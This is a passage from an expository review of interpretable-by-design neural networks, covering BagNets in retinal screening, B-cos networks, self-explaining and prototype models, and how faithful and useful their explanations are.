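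The penalty had a much larger effect on overlap with lesions. In 15 test images where an ophthalmologist marked the lesions, the share of patches with positive scores that contained a lesion rose from 21.9% without the penalty to 79.1% with it. When she looked again at the few patches that seemed to be mistakes, she decided that almost all of them probably contained a lesion she had missed, although by then she knew the model had picked them out.

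The penalty improved the evidence that the model used, but the two maps were equally faithful. Although nearly four in five of the patches that raised the first model's disease logit contained no marked lesion, its map was still faithful because those patches did raise the logit.

The sparsity penalty also had a serious side effect. When Djoumessi and colleagues trained the models to predict all five grades, the sparse BagNet never recognised grade 3 and graded 95% of these eyes as moderate. They blame the architecture, which was not designed for the larger lesions of advanced disease. But the BagNet without the penalty used patches of the same size and classified 52% of grade 3 eyes correctly, so the penalty must be responsible for much of the failure. Overall accuracy was only slightly lower with the penalty (85.0%, compared with 86.4% without it) because grades 3 and 4 make up only about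 4% of the images.

A different penalty may suit larger areas of disease. In *Soft-CAM*, Djoumessi and Berens (2025) added the same kind of map layer to ordinary networks and tested two penalties on chest X-rays with pneumonia. The penalty that pushes scores to zero kept more of the evidence inside the radiologists' boxes. With a ridge penalty, which shrinks scores without forcing them to zero, the maps covered more of the area inside the boxes. In these experiments, the maps that did best in patch-removal tests of faithfulness did not always agree best with clinicians' marks.

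### The reader study

Whether such maps help doctors has to be tested with doctors. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse BagNet for the harder task of telling healthy eyes from those with any retinopathy, including the mild stage. It reached 90.6% accuracy on the test images, compared with 91.4% for ResNet-50. The gap varied widely on ten datasets from other sources. The BagNet scored 97.3% against ResNet-50's 94.9% on a dataset from India, but 77.3% against 87.7% on one from Paraguay.

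The team drew boxes around the patches with the most evidence, at most 12 per image, and compared them with lesions that three ophthalmologists had marked in 65 images. About 96% of the boxes contained a lesion, compared with 78% in mild cases alone. The team did not measure how many lesions the boxes missed, since a clinician does not need to see every lesion to make the diagnosis.

Six ophthalmologists, including three of the study's authors, then judged images first without AI, then with the model's prediction and confidence, and finally with the boxes as well. Each condition used 60 images, 20 each of healthy, mild and moderate eyes. The team chose the images so that the model was right on exactly 15 of every 20.

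| | No AI | Prediction only | Prediction and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all images | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Accuracy, healthy eyes | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy, mild retinopathy | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Time per image | 15.2 s | 15.9 s | 11.7 s |

Accuracy rose by 17.5 percentage points in total, but 14.7 of those points came with the prediction alone. That brought the readers about level with the model, which scored 75% by design. The boxes seem to have helped most with mild cases, where accuracy rose by a further 11.6 points, but with so few readers and images, this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13).

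The effect on speed is much clearer. The prediction alone saved no time, but adding the boxes cut the time per image by about a quarter (p < 0.0001), probably because readers no longer had to search the whole retina.

Faster reading could be dangerous if it made doctors accept the model's mistakes. The study found no significant change in accuracy on the images the model got wrong, but each condition had only 15 of these, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

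The study also can't show whether the boxes helped because they were faithful. None of the readers saw boxes from a post-hoc method, and any boxes that landed on lesions might have saved as much time. The boxes also gave only part of the explanation, leaving out the evidence against disease and any positive evidence beyond the top 12 patches.

### Adding context with a transformer

Djoumessi, Ofosu Mensah and Berens (2025), in *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Medical Image Classification*, tried to give a BagNet more context while keeping its map. BagNet-33 first turns each patch into a description. An attention layer then adds information to each description from others in the same window of the grid. A second attention layer does the same on a copy of the grid at half the resolution, to bring in wider context. The model adds the two results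 together, refines them, scores each position for each class and averages the scores.

The map therefore still determines the logit exactly, but a single score can now depend on pixels outside its own 33-pixel patch. Patches start every 8 pixels, so a window of 10 positions spans 9 × 8 + 33 = 105 pixels, and the lower-resolution copy and the convolutions in the attention layers can extend this further. A high score at one spot might come partly from a lesion elsewhere in the window, though this influence is still more limited than in a transformer whose attention covers the whole image.

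A prediction can easily be an exact sum of the scores in a map even if those scores are not local. In *TTE-CAM*, Djoumessi and Berens (2026) took a trained ResNet-50, moved its classifier ahead of the averaging step and reused the weights. The predictive performance stayed the same, and the map was identical to one from class activation mapping, an existing post-hoc method. They call the map faithful because the prediction comes entirely from it, but each score can depend on most of the image, so Brendel and Bethge's objection to maps from ordinary networks still applies.

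The team tested the hybrid on two eye diseases, using either a BagNet or a ResNet to produce the descriptions. The second disease, age-related macular degeneration, damages the centre of the retina and tends to produce larger lesions.

| Model | Retinopathy, 5 grades | Macular degeneration, 6 grades |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 85.7% | 78.2% |
| BagNet-33 | 85.9% | 74.5% |
| Hybrid with ResNet | 85.4% | 78.6% |
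| Hybrid with BagNet | 86.0% | 76.8% |
| Hybrid with BagNet, sparse | 85.3% | 77.3% |

Adding context barely changed the BagNet's accuracy on retinopathy but raised it by 2.3 points on macular degeneration, as one would expect if patch size was the problem. The sparse hybrid also performed better on the late stages of retinopathy than the earlier sparse BagNet.

The team used 81 retinal photographs with lesions outlined pixel by pixel to check whether the maps marked real lesions. The sparse hybrid with a BagNet had the highest share of positive patches that contained a lesion, ahead of the plain BagNet. The hybrid with a ResNet did worse, probably because its map is coarser.

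The team also removed the highest-scoring patches and measured the drop in confidence. The sparse BagNet version did best on retinopathy, while the sparse ResNet version beat it on macular degeneration. The study did not test the new maps with clinicians, so it does not show whether they help anyone make decisions.

### Joining a BagNet to a global branch

Distal myopathy is a group of inherited muscle diseases that change the brightness of particular muscles on magnetic resonance images. *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues, 2025) combines a BagNet-33 with a ResNet-50 to recognise it, using 1,371 images. At each position, an attention gate uses features from both networks to compute a weight between 0 and 1. Multiplying the BagNet's features by this weight suppresses positions that seem irrelevant. The final classifier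 receives the gated features and a summary from each network.

The combined model reached 94.8% accuracy, compared with 93.6% for the ResNet branch and 85.0% for the BagNet branch. On a public set of breast ultrasound images, the BagNet branch reached 66.0% and the ResNet branch 81.8%, so small patches seem to have missed a lot of useful information there too.

This kind of fusion removes the BagNet's guarantee. The gate's weights depend on the ResNet, which sees most of the image, so a highlighted position no longer reflects only its own patch. The ResNet's summary also goes straight to the classifier and can change the answer without changing the map. The published maps show the strength of the features at each position rather than class scores, and they do not add up to the logit.

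A deletion test gave no evidence that the maps were faithful. The team blurred each image step by step, starting with the regions that the map ranked highest, and then repeated this starting with the lowest. The score is the average difference in the model's confidence between the two orders. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a good map should score well above 0. The fused map scored 0.002 on the muscle images, so the ranking made practically no difference, although blurring is a mild way of removing evidence and may have left much of the signal intact.

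The maps did not mark the disease well either. A senior radiologist had outlined the affected areas in only five images. On average, 30% of the fused map's total weight fell inside those outlines, about twice the share for the BagNet branch alone.

Seven radiologists with between one and nine years of experience reviewed the same five maps. A few called individual maps "fairly useful", and some liked being able to tell healthy from diseased muscle. Most complained that the maps were too broad, highlighted areas outside the muscles or missed parts they should have covered. None agreed that the maps avoided irrelevant or misleading areas. Five said they distrusted the model and the other two leaned that way, with good reason, since the deletion score was so close to zero. The study did not measure whether the maps changed anyone's diagnosis.

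## Networks that write a linear model for each input

A BagNet ends in a linear classifier whose weights are the same for every image. Other hybrid models use a neural network to produce a new set of weights for each input. A simple formula, usually a weighted sum, then combines these weights with readable features to make the prediction. The user reads the weights as the explanation.

Suppose a lender records three features for each applicant: income and debt, both in tens of thousands of dollars, and years in the current job. The network receives all three features and outputs a weight for each. The logit for approval is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight, and the logit for rejection is always 0.

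| | A's value | A's weight | Contribution | B's value | B's weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Debt | 2 | −1.5 | −3 | 2 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Years in job | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Logit | | | −0.8 | | | 2 |

Applicant A's probability of approval is 0.310 and applicant B's is 0.881. They have the same income and debt, but debt counts three times as heavily against A, perhaps because the network learned that debt is riskier for people who have just changed jobs. An ordinary linear model would have to give debt the same weight for everyone.

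The table gives the final sum exactly, but it doesn't show why A's debt weight is −1.5, because the network that produced that weight is a black box. A also can't be sure that paying off half the debt would lead to approval. If the weights stayed the same, the logit would rise by 1.5 to 0.7, which is enough. But the lender would run the new application through the network again, and the weights might change.

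### Contextual Explanation Networks

Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing (2017), in *Contextual Explanation Networks*, divide the input into two parts. The context c can be anything a neural network can process, such as a satellite image. The attributes x are variables that people can read, such as survey answers. The network receives only the context and outputs the parameters θ of a simple model, which receives only the attributes. In general form,

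P(Y | x, c) = ∫ P(Y | x, θ) P(θ | c) dθ

Here P(θ | c) is the probability that the network assigns to the parameters θ in context c, and P(Y | x, θ) is the simple model's prediction with those parameters. The integral averages the predictions over all parameters. In the experiments, the network outputs a single set of parameters φ(c), so the right-hand side is P(Y | x, θ = φ(c)).

An unrestricted network could produce a different formula for every input, which would make overfitting likely and leave people with no overall pattern to study. Al-Shedivat and colleagues therefore train a small dictionary of K linear models, each with few non-zero weights, and let the network choose only how to mix them:

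φ(c) = α₁(c)θ₁ + … + α_K(c)θ_K

The mixing weights α are never negative and add up to 1. With one entry in the dictionary, the system is an ordinary linear model, and it becomes more flexible as the dictionary grows. A person can read every entry in advance.

One test was to classify clusters of households in Uganda as poor or not poor, with satellite images as the context and 65 survey variables as the attributes. Although the dictionary had 16 entries, the network tended to pick one of two formulas, one mostly for urban areas and the other for rural ones. The two formulas weighted variables such as the reliability of the water source quite differently. The model was 81.5% accurate, compared with 75.7% for a single linear model on the survey variables and 77.4% for an ordinary neural network that received both kinds of data. The test set had only 142 clusters, so the lead over the neural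 network amounts to about six clusters.

This design fails if the context alone can predict the answer. The network can then learn to output one set of weights whenever the answer is "poor" and another whenever it is "not poor". The predictions may be excellent, but they don't really depend on the attributes. The risk is greatest when the attributes come from the context itself. In a film-review experiment, for example, the network received the full text and the linear model received word counts from the same text. The linear model misclassified only 5.92% of reviews, but that accuracy does not show whether its predictions depended on the word counts.

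Al-Shedivat and colleagues propose rewarding the model during training when the weights alone leave the answer uncertain. They measure this uncertainty by the conditional entropy H(Y | θ), which is 0 if the weights determine the answer. In the poverty model, it was about 77% of its maximum for one formula and 72% for the other. They consider these values high, but with two classes, 77% corresponds to a split of roughly 78 to 22, so the choice of formula still reveals quite a lot about the answer.

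They also prove that the attributes add at least (δ − 1)/log|Y| − ε to the accuracy, where δ is a lower limit on the entropy, |Y| is the number of classes and ε is the error rate. With two classes, δ cannot exceed 1 bit, so this bound is never above zero and guarantees no gain in accuracy for tasks like these.

An experiment by Al-Shedivat and colleagues provides better evidence. They trained ordinary networks on clean handwritten digits and film reviews, then used LIME to explain the predictions in terms of attributes to which they had added noise. LIME's linear models matched the networks almost perfectly even when the attributes were essentially pure noise, so a user would have had no reason to suspect that the explanation was meaningless.

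A Contextual Explanation Network makes its predictions from the noisy attributes, and its error rose with the noise. Users can therefore tell from the higher error that the attributes are poor. The increase also shows that these models depended on their attributes, since noise would have made no difference if the context alone had determined the predictions. The comparison is somewhat unfair to LIME, though, because the networks it explained never received the noisy attributes.

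### Self-explaining neural networks

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, use the same input for the weights and the features:

f(x) = θ(x) · h(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θ_k(x)h_k(x)

The function h turns the input into a small number of concepts, and θ gives each concept a weight. For a table such as the loan data, the concepts can be the original features. Single pixels make poor units of explanation, so for images a network learns the concepts as well.

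If θ can be any function of the input, this form doesn't restrict the model. Suppose a black box has computed applicant A's logit of −0.8. The network could output a weight of −0.8/4 = −0.2 for income and 0 for the other two features. The weighted sum would equal the logit exactly, but these weights would attribute the rejection entirely to income. For applicant B, an income weight of 2/4 = 0.5 would reproduce the logit of 2. This works for any function as long as income is not zero, so an exact sum doesn't show what drove the prediction.

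Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola add a penalty that pushes the weights to behave like constants near each input. If they really were constant, raising a feature by a small amount would change the logit by that amount times the feature's weight. The gradient of f, which lists how fast the logit changes with each feature, would then equal θ(x). When the concepts are the original features, the penalty is the distance between the two:

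‖∇f(x) − θ(x)‖

By the product rule, ∇f(x) = θ(x) + Σ xᵢ∇θᵢ(x). The penalty is therefore the size of the second term, the part of the logit's gradient that comes from changes in the weights. For learned concepts, the penalty becomes ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ(x)‖, where J(x) contains the derivatives of the concepts with respect to the input.

Suppose applicant A's logit changes by 0.5 per unit of income, −1.5 per unit of debt and 0.2 per year in the job. The original weights (0.5, −1.5, 0.2) match this gradient, so the penalty is 0. The misleading weights (−0.2, 0, 0) produce the same logit but differ from the gradient by (0.7, −1.5, 0.2), so the penalty is 1.67.

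The full training loss has three terms:

loss = classification loss + λ · gradient penalty + ξ · reconstruction loss

A second network rebuilds the input from the concepts, and the reconstruction loss discourages the first network from discarding information. The training also favours concepts that are mostly inactive, so that they overlap less. Nobody specifies the concepts in advance, so people work out what each one represents by looking at the training examples that activate it most. In a model of handwritten digits, for example, one concept seemed to represent diagonal strokes, which are common in 7s.

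Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested the design on handwritten digits, several small public tables and a dataset of COMPAS risk scores. It lost little accuracy. On the digits, accuracy was 99.11% without the gradient penalty and 98.7% with the strongest penalty they tried. On the COMPAS data, the model reached 82.02%, compared with 78.54% for logistic regression, an ordinary linear classifier. However, these datasets are easy or small. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the model reached only 78.56%, while Al-Shedivat and colleagues got 90.8% with a larger network.

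To measure stability, they searched near each input x for the point x′ where the weights had changed most in relation to the concepts:

max ‖θ(x) − θ(x′)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

The self-explaining networks consistently had better (lower) scores than LIME and the other post-hoc methods. In one example, adding slight noise to a digit changed an ordinary network's probability by no more than 0.0001, but the post-hoc explanations changed visibly. The penalty also made explanations more consistent for two people in the COMPAS data who differed only in race. The better scores are expected, because the networks were trained to have stable weights and the test measures that stability. Stability is also different from faithfulness, since an explanation that never changed would be perfectly stable whether or not it was faithful to the model.

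### An attack on the concepts

The explanation consists of concepts as well as weights, and the stability score treats a change in the concepts as an excuse for a change in the weights. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, took advantage of this. They trained a self-explaining network with 12 concepts on handwritten digits and started with a picture of a 9. They then searched for an altered picture x* that minimised

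‖h(x*) − h(picture of a 2)‖ + λ · classification loss for the label 9

The first term pulls the concepts towards those of a 2, while the second keeps the prediction at 9. No pixel value could change by more than 0.3. The altered picture still looked like a 9 and the model still classified it as one, but its concepts were close to those of the 2.

The attack worked across the test set. For each altered picture, Zheng and colleagues measured the distance between its concepts and those of the closest of 100 possible targets showing other digits. These distances were generally smaller than the distance between an unaltered picture's concepts and those of the most similar picture of the same digit.

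Stable weights did not prevent this because the attack changed the concepts a lot but hardly changed the weights, which left the stability score close to perfect. The gradient penalty doesn't help either, because it penalizes the logit for responding to the concepts differently from what the weights suggest but doesn't limit how sharply the concepts respond to the pixels. Large changes in several concepts can also cancel out in the weighted sum and leave the prediction unchanged. Zheng and colleagues also successfully attacked a second design, whose weights are the same for every input and therefore perfectly stable by definition. They suggest training the concepts to resist such attacks or limiting how fast the concepts can change.

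Zheng and colleagues had expected the weights to change along with the concepts, and they left this puzzle for later work. Strangely, the weights for a 9 still gave the answer 9 when combined with concepts close to those of a 2. The weights may have contained much of the decision. The gradient penalty keeps them nearly constant around each picture, but the network can still output one set of weights for all 9s and another for all 2s. This would be the same failure as in a Contextual Explanation Network whose context determines the answer.

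### Hypernetworks for tables

Researchers call a network that outputs the weights of another model a hypernetwork. Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka, in *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data* (2024), use one to produce a linear classifier for each row of a table, with no learned concepts. The logit for class c is

z_c = w_{c,1}(x)x₁ + … + w_{c,M}(x)x_M + w_{c,0}(x)

and the contribution of feature m is w_{c,m}(x)x_m, as in the loan table. The training loss adds a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which pushes unnecessary ones towards zero.

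Kadra and colleagues rely on the shared network, rather than a gradient penalty, to produce similar weights for similar rows. The penalty on the size of the weights does not rule out misleading weights like those for applicant A. For a single row, putting all the weight on the feature with the largest absolute value reaches a given logit with the smallest penalty. The constant term w_{c,0}(x) also varies with the input, so it could account for part of the prediction without attributing that part to any feature.

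One test of the weights used a toy dataset with two interlocking crescents of points. The full model classified every point correctly. The linear formula for one point was right 84% of the time when applied to its ten nearest neighbours from each class, and 77% of the time for 200 neighbours. The formulas are useful beyond the point they were made for, but they don't precisely describe what the model does nearby.

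On 35 real datasets, the hypernetwork ranked significantly higher than logistic regression and decision trees. It did not differ significantly from an ordinary network of the same type or from CatBoost, a strong method that combines many decision trees. The hypernetwork's explanations for a census dataset took 0.02 seconds, compared with 565 seconds for SHAP, a post-hoc method that estimates each feature's average effect across many combinations of the other features.

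The explanations were less impressive. Kadra and colleagues tested them on synthetic data using a faithfulness score, which compares each feature's stated importance with the effect of removing it and is at best 1.

| Relationship in the data | Hypernetwork | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.987 | 0.882 | 0.974 |
| Piecewise | 0.841 | 0.929 | 0.981 |
| Non-linear | 0.621 | 0.796 | 0.926 |

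The hypernetwork did best on linear data, where one fixed set of weights would have been enough, and worst on non-linear data, where a neural network is most useful. This is likely because removing a feature also changes the weights, while the stated contributions are calculated as if the weights stay the same. LIME and SHAP were used to explain an ordinary network, so the scores do not compare explanations of a single model, but they do show that the built-in explanation was less faithful to its model than the two post-hoc explanations were to theirs.

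### B-cos networks

In *B-cos Networks*, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022) modify the units of an ordinary image classifier so that its layers together amount to a single linear map, which is different for each image and doesn't require a separate network to produce its weights.

An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results. This sum depends on the lengths of the two lists of numbers, treated as vectors, and the angle between them:

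ordinary unit: w · x = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos(x, w)

B-cos unit: ‖x‖ |cos(x, w)|^B × sign(cos(x, w))

In a B-cos unit, w always has length 1, and B is a number the developers choose, often 2. If w = (0.6, 0.8) and B = 2, the input (3, 4) points in the same direction as w, so the cosine is 1 and the output is 5, the most any input of length 5 can produce. The input (5, 0) has the same length but a cosine of 0.6. An ordinary unit would output 3, but the B-cos unit outputs 5 × 0.6² = 1.8.

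One can rewrite this output as a weighted sum with weights |cos(x, w)|^(B−1) × w. For the input (5, 0), these are 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48), and 0.36 × 5 + 0.48 × 0 = 1.8. Every layer is then a matrix multiplied by its input, and multiplying the matrices together gives one matrix for the whole network:

f(x) = W(x)x

Each class has its own row in W(x). Multiplying each pixel value by the corresponding entry in that row gives an evidence map whose values add up exactly to the class's logit.

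As the loan example showed, an exact sum is not enough. Many ordinary networks also amount to a linear map plus a constant for each input, but their maps are usually noisy and hard to read. Böhle and colleagues expect B-cos maps to be more meaningful because a unit reaches its maximum output only when its weights point in the same direction as its input. Training pushes up the logit for the correct class, so the weights gradually come to resemble patterns typical of that class. The rows of W(x) look like parts of the object when drawn as pictures.

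The map is exact only for the image it was computed from. In the small example, with the weights held fixed at (0.36, 0.48), raising the second value from 0 to 1 would increase the output from 1.8 to 2.28. The actual output is 2.83, because the new input is also better aligned with w. B-cos networks have no gradient penalty to keep such differences small. Their maps show how the logit divides among the pixels, but a user has to run the network again to find the effect of changing a pixel.

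On ImageNet, B-cos versions of four standard networks were between 1.9 points less accurate and 0.6 points more accurate than the originals. The B-cos DenseNet-121 reached 73.3%, compared with 74.4% for the original, and longer training closed the gap. The 73.3% is well above the original BagNet-33's 66.7%, because a B-cos network can use the whole image. But a B-cos network lacks the BagNet's guarantee that a patch's score depends on that patch alone, since a change at one edge of the picture can alter the weights everywhere. B-cos networks were also up to 60% slower than ordinary networks of the same size.

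To test the maps, Böhle and colleagues put nine images of different classes in a 3×3 grid and measured how much of the positive evidence for each class fell on the correct image. The B-cos maps came close to a perfect score and beat every post-hoc method tested, both on the same networks and on the originals. The grids used images that the networks had classified correctly with high confidence, so this was a fairly easy test. It also doesn't show whether the maps pick out the right details within each image.

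*FaCT* (2025) combines B-cos layers with learned concepts. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses the values inside the network as a set of concepts, only a few of which are active at a time. Because the remaining layers still amount to a linear map, one can calculate exactly how much each concept contributes to each logit and trace the concept back to the pixels. As in self-explaining networks, people still have to work out what each concept means.

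### B-cos language models

In *B-cos LM*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) convert existing language models instead of training new ones. They start with BERT, a widely used model for classifying text, and replace its linear steps with B-cos versions (B = 1.5). They remove all the constant terms, which would otherwise affect the prediction without appearing in the explanation, and then train the converted model on the task.

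Accuracy fell by about 1 point on news topics and hate speech, but by 4.2 points on film reviews, from 94.1% to 89.9%. Extra training on general text before the task raised film-review accuracy to 91.8%.

The table gives comprehensiveness in percentage points, averaged over different numbers of deleted words.

| Explanation | News topics | Film reviews | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best post-hoc method on ordinary BERT | 52.2 | 58.3 | 44.9 |
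| Best post-hoc method on B-cos BERT | 58.0 | 70.1 | 44.9 |
| Built-in explanation of B-cos BERT | 64.2 | 75.3 | 59.7 |

Wang and colleagues emphasise that B-cos BERT's built-in explanations lead the best post-hoc methods on ordinary BERT by an average of 14.6 points. Part of this lead comes from the model, because deleting important words does more damage to B-cos BERT. Comparing explanations of B-cos BERT alone is fairer, and the built-in ones still lead by 8.7 points on average. They also take only 0.08 seconds for 100 reviews, compared with 6.8 seconds for LIME on ordinary BERT.

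Five annotators also found the B-cos explanations easier to understand than those from three post-hoc methods and agreed with them more often, which is evidence of plausibility. The annotators were students of computer science or computational linguistics, so other users might judge differently.

The conversion can make a model more biased. In the hate-speech test set, 49.0% of the examples containing the word "black" are labeled hateful. Ordinary BERT labeled 52.9% of them hateful, B-cos BERT with B = 1.5 labeled 56.9%, and a version with B = 2.5 labeled 73.5%. A higher B concentrates the evidence on fewer words, which makes an explanation shorter but can also make the model rely too much on a single word. The explanation may help developers notice the problem. Wang and colleagues tested only text classifiers, not models that generate text.

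### B-cos networks for molecules and other graphs

*B-cos GNNs* (Groß, Solanki and Wolf, 2026) extends the method to graph neural networks, which process nodes and the links between them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. For each node, each layer adds up the values of the node's neighbours and passes the result through a small network. Addition is already linear, so replacing the small networks with B-cos layers is enough to divide the prediction for a molecule exactly among its atoms.

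One benchmark consists of molecules with a ring of six carbon atoms and two atoms of the same halogen attached to it. The class depends on which halogen it is and where on the ring the two atoms sit, so the correct explanation is those eight atoms. Groß and colleagues compared each method's eight highest-ranked atoms with the correct eight, dividing the number of atoms in both sets by the number in at least one. The B-cos network scored 0.96 out of 1. The best post-hoc method scored 0.83, and GSAT, another graph network with built-in explanations, scored 0.48.

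The loss of accuracy was larger on real chemistry data than on ImageNet. The F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.80 to 0.72 on compounds tested against lung cancer cells and from 0.79 to 0.73 on molecules tested against HIV.

Groß and colleagues point out that overlap with the known atoms measures plausibility. They treat the exact sum as a guarantee of faithfulness, but misleading weights can also add up correctly. The high overlap suggests that alignment leads to sensible weights, at least on benchmarks with a known right answer. Neither of the two real chemistry datasets has a known right answer, so nobody can yet make the same check where accuracy fell the most.

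## Networks that compare an input with stored examples

Some hybrid models explain a prediction by comparing the input with stored training examples, much as doctors and birdwatchers often justify a judgment by comparing the case with one they already know. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, and the last step compares this list with those of the stored examples. The explanation consists of the examples that most influenced the prediction.

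### Neighbours at every layer

The k-nearest-neighbours method finds the k training examples closest to a new input and predicts the most common label among them. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, apply this idea inside a network that has already been through ordinary training. They leave its weights alone and change only how it arrives at an answer:

1. Run all the training images through the network and store the output of every layer.
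2. Run the new image through the network and find, at each layer, the 75 training images with the most similar outputs.
3. For each class, count the neighbours at all layers that have a different label.
4. Make the same count for several hundred held-out images, using their correct labels. The class's score is the share of these images whose count is at least as high as the new image's.
5. Predict the class with the highest score. This score is the prediction's *credibility*.

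With three layers, for example, a picture of a digit has 225 neighbours. Suppose 15 of them are not labelled 7. If 600 of 750 held-out images have a count of 15 or more, the class "7" gets a score of 600/750 = 0.8.

The change hardly affected accuracy, which went from 99.2% to 99.1% on handwritten digits and from 90.6% to 90.9% on photographs of house numbers. Its main benefit is a warning when the training data offers little support for an answer. When a network trained on house numbers was shown pictures of animals and objects, its ordinary probability for the predicted class averaged 52%, while credibility averaged 15%. The two numbers are not quite comparable, because credibility also varies widely for genuine house numbers.

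Papernot and McDaniel also used neighbours to investigate a known error. A standard ImageNet network had classified a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball", and earlier researchers had suspected racial bias. The ten nearest training images from the basketball class showed seven black players and three white ones, often with a ball in the air. When Papernot and McDaniel cropped out the ball, the prediction changed to "racket", and the nearest images from that class all showed white tennis players against a green background. They conclude that the ball probably contributed to the "basketball" prediction, perhaps along with skin colour.

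The crop is better evidence for this than the neighbours are. The search covered only the predicted class, so it would have returned basketball players whatever had caused the error. The ordinary network also seems to have made this prediction without a vote among neighbours, which would make them a post-hoc explanation. When neighbours vote, their labels fully determine the answer, but ten pictures from one layer are only a small part of that vote.

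### A weighted vote of training examples

Card, Zhang and Smith (2018), in *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers*, train the network specifically for voting. Every training example votes for its own label, with a weight that depends on its distance d from the new input in the network's final layer:

weight = exp(−d²)

P(class k) = total weight of the examples labelled k / total weight of all examples

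Using the whole training set at every step would be too slow, so during training the network predicts each example's label from the other examples in the same small batch. This invented example has only four training reviews.

| Training review | Label | Distance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Positive | 0.5 | 0.779 |
| B | Negative | 0.8 | 0.527 |
| C | Negative | 1.0 | 0.368 |
| D | Positive | 2.0 | 0.018 |

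The positive reviews have a total weight of 0.797 and the negative ones 0.895, so the probability of "negative" is 0.895/1.692 = 0.529. The closest review is positive, so a user who saw only that one would wrongly assume that the positive reviews had more total weight.

On film reviews, the single closest example had the same label as the full model's prediction 95% of the time. On programming questions sorted into 20 topics, this was true 81% of the time, and even the closest 100 examples reproduced only 89% of the predictions. The complete explanation is exact, but it can include tens of thousands of examples.

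Accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of an ordinary network's on eight of nine datasets, covering tables, images and text. On the ninth, a dataset of forest cover types, it fell from 77.4% to 76.0%.

Dividing by the total weight hides how much support a prediction has. If the training set contains only one positive review 3 units from the input and three negative reviews 4 units away, the probability of "positive" is 0.997 even though all the weights are close to zero. Card and colleagues therefore base their credibility score on the total weight before the division. In one of their examples, the model correctly recognised a pair of wide-legged trousers, but the weights were low because most trousers in the training data had narrow legs.

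They acknowledge that it is still hard to explain why the network gave an example a particular weight. The table shows that review A counted most, but the reason could be its opinion of the acting, its length or the name of a director.

### How ProtoPNet makes a prediction

Comparing parts of images instead of whole images makes the reason for a match more specific. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) presents ProtoPNet, a network designed to do this and tested mainly on photographs of 200 bird species. For each species, it stores ten prototypes, which are examples or parts of examples that it compares with new inputs. One prototype might represent the head of a red-bellied woodpecker.

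A prediction takes four steps:

1. A convolutional network turns the image into a 7×7 grid and describes each position with a few hundred numbers.
2. The model calculates the squared distance d² between each prototype and the description at each position, then converts it into a similarity score.
3. For each prototype, the model keeps only the highest of the 49 scores, which measures how strongly the part is present anywhere in the image.
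4. A linear layer multiplies these scores by fixed weights and adds them up to get each species' logit.

The formula for similarity is

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. If ε is 0.0001, a squared distance of 0.01 gives a similarity of 4.6, while 0.1 gives 2.4 and 1 gives 0.7, so only close matches score highly. In one picture of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head scored 6.499 against a head prototype and the wing scored 4.392 against a wing prototype. With weights of 1, these two matches would add 10.9 to the logit for that species.

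### How ProtoPNet learns its prototypes

Training has three stages. The first adjusts the convolutional network and the prototypes together, using the loss

loss = classification loss + λ₁ · clustering cost + λ₂ · separation cost

The clustering cost is the average, over all training images, of the smallest squared distance between any patch of the image and any prototype of the correct species. Reducing it tends to bring at least one patch of each image close to a prototype of its own species. The separation cost is the negative of the same average, computed with prototypes of the other species, so reducing it pushes patches away from those prototypes. If an image's smallest squared distance is 0.2 for its own species and 1.5 for the others, it adds 0.2 to the average for the clustering cost and −1.5 to the average for the separation cost.

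During this stage, the weights in the final layer stay fixed. A prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species.

The second stage lets the model show its prototypes to people. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, points out that a model can use prototypes in its predictions without making their meaning explicit. For instance, a prototype might be the average of a class, which matches no actual picture. ProtoPNet replaces each prototype with the description of the nearest training patch from the same species, so every prototype has a source image, and the user sees the relevant part of it. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, replacements that alter the prototypes only slightly cannot change a correct prediction that the model made with enough confidence.

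The last stage adjusts only the final layer. A penalty pushes the weights between each prototype and species other than its own towards zero, so the model relies less on evidence against a species.

### Accuracy on bird species

Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNets with ordinary networks of the same type on pictures cropped to the bird.

| Underlying network | ProtoPNet | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
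| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |

The prototypes raised the accuracy of the two VGG networks and lowered that of the others by 0.3 to 3.5 percentage points. Adding the logits of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, but the explanation then has 30 prototypes for each species. On uncropped pictures, single ProtoPNets reached only 72.7% to 75.7%.

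As in a BagNet, the final sum is exact. But this doesn't guarantee that the two parts are alike in a way a person would recognise, or that the model compared only what is inside the boxes, though the explanation implies both.

### Similar to the network but not to a person

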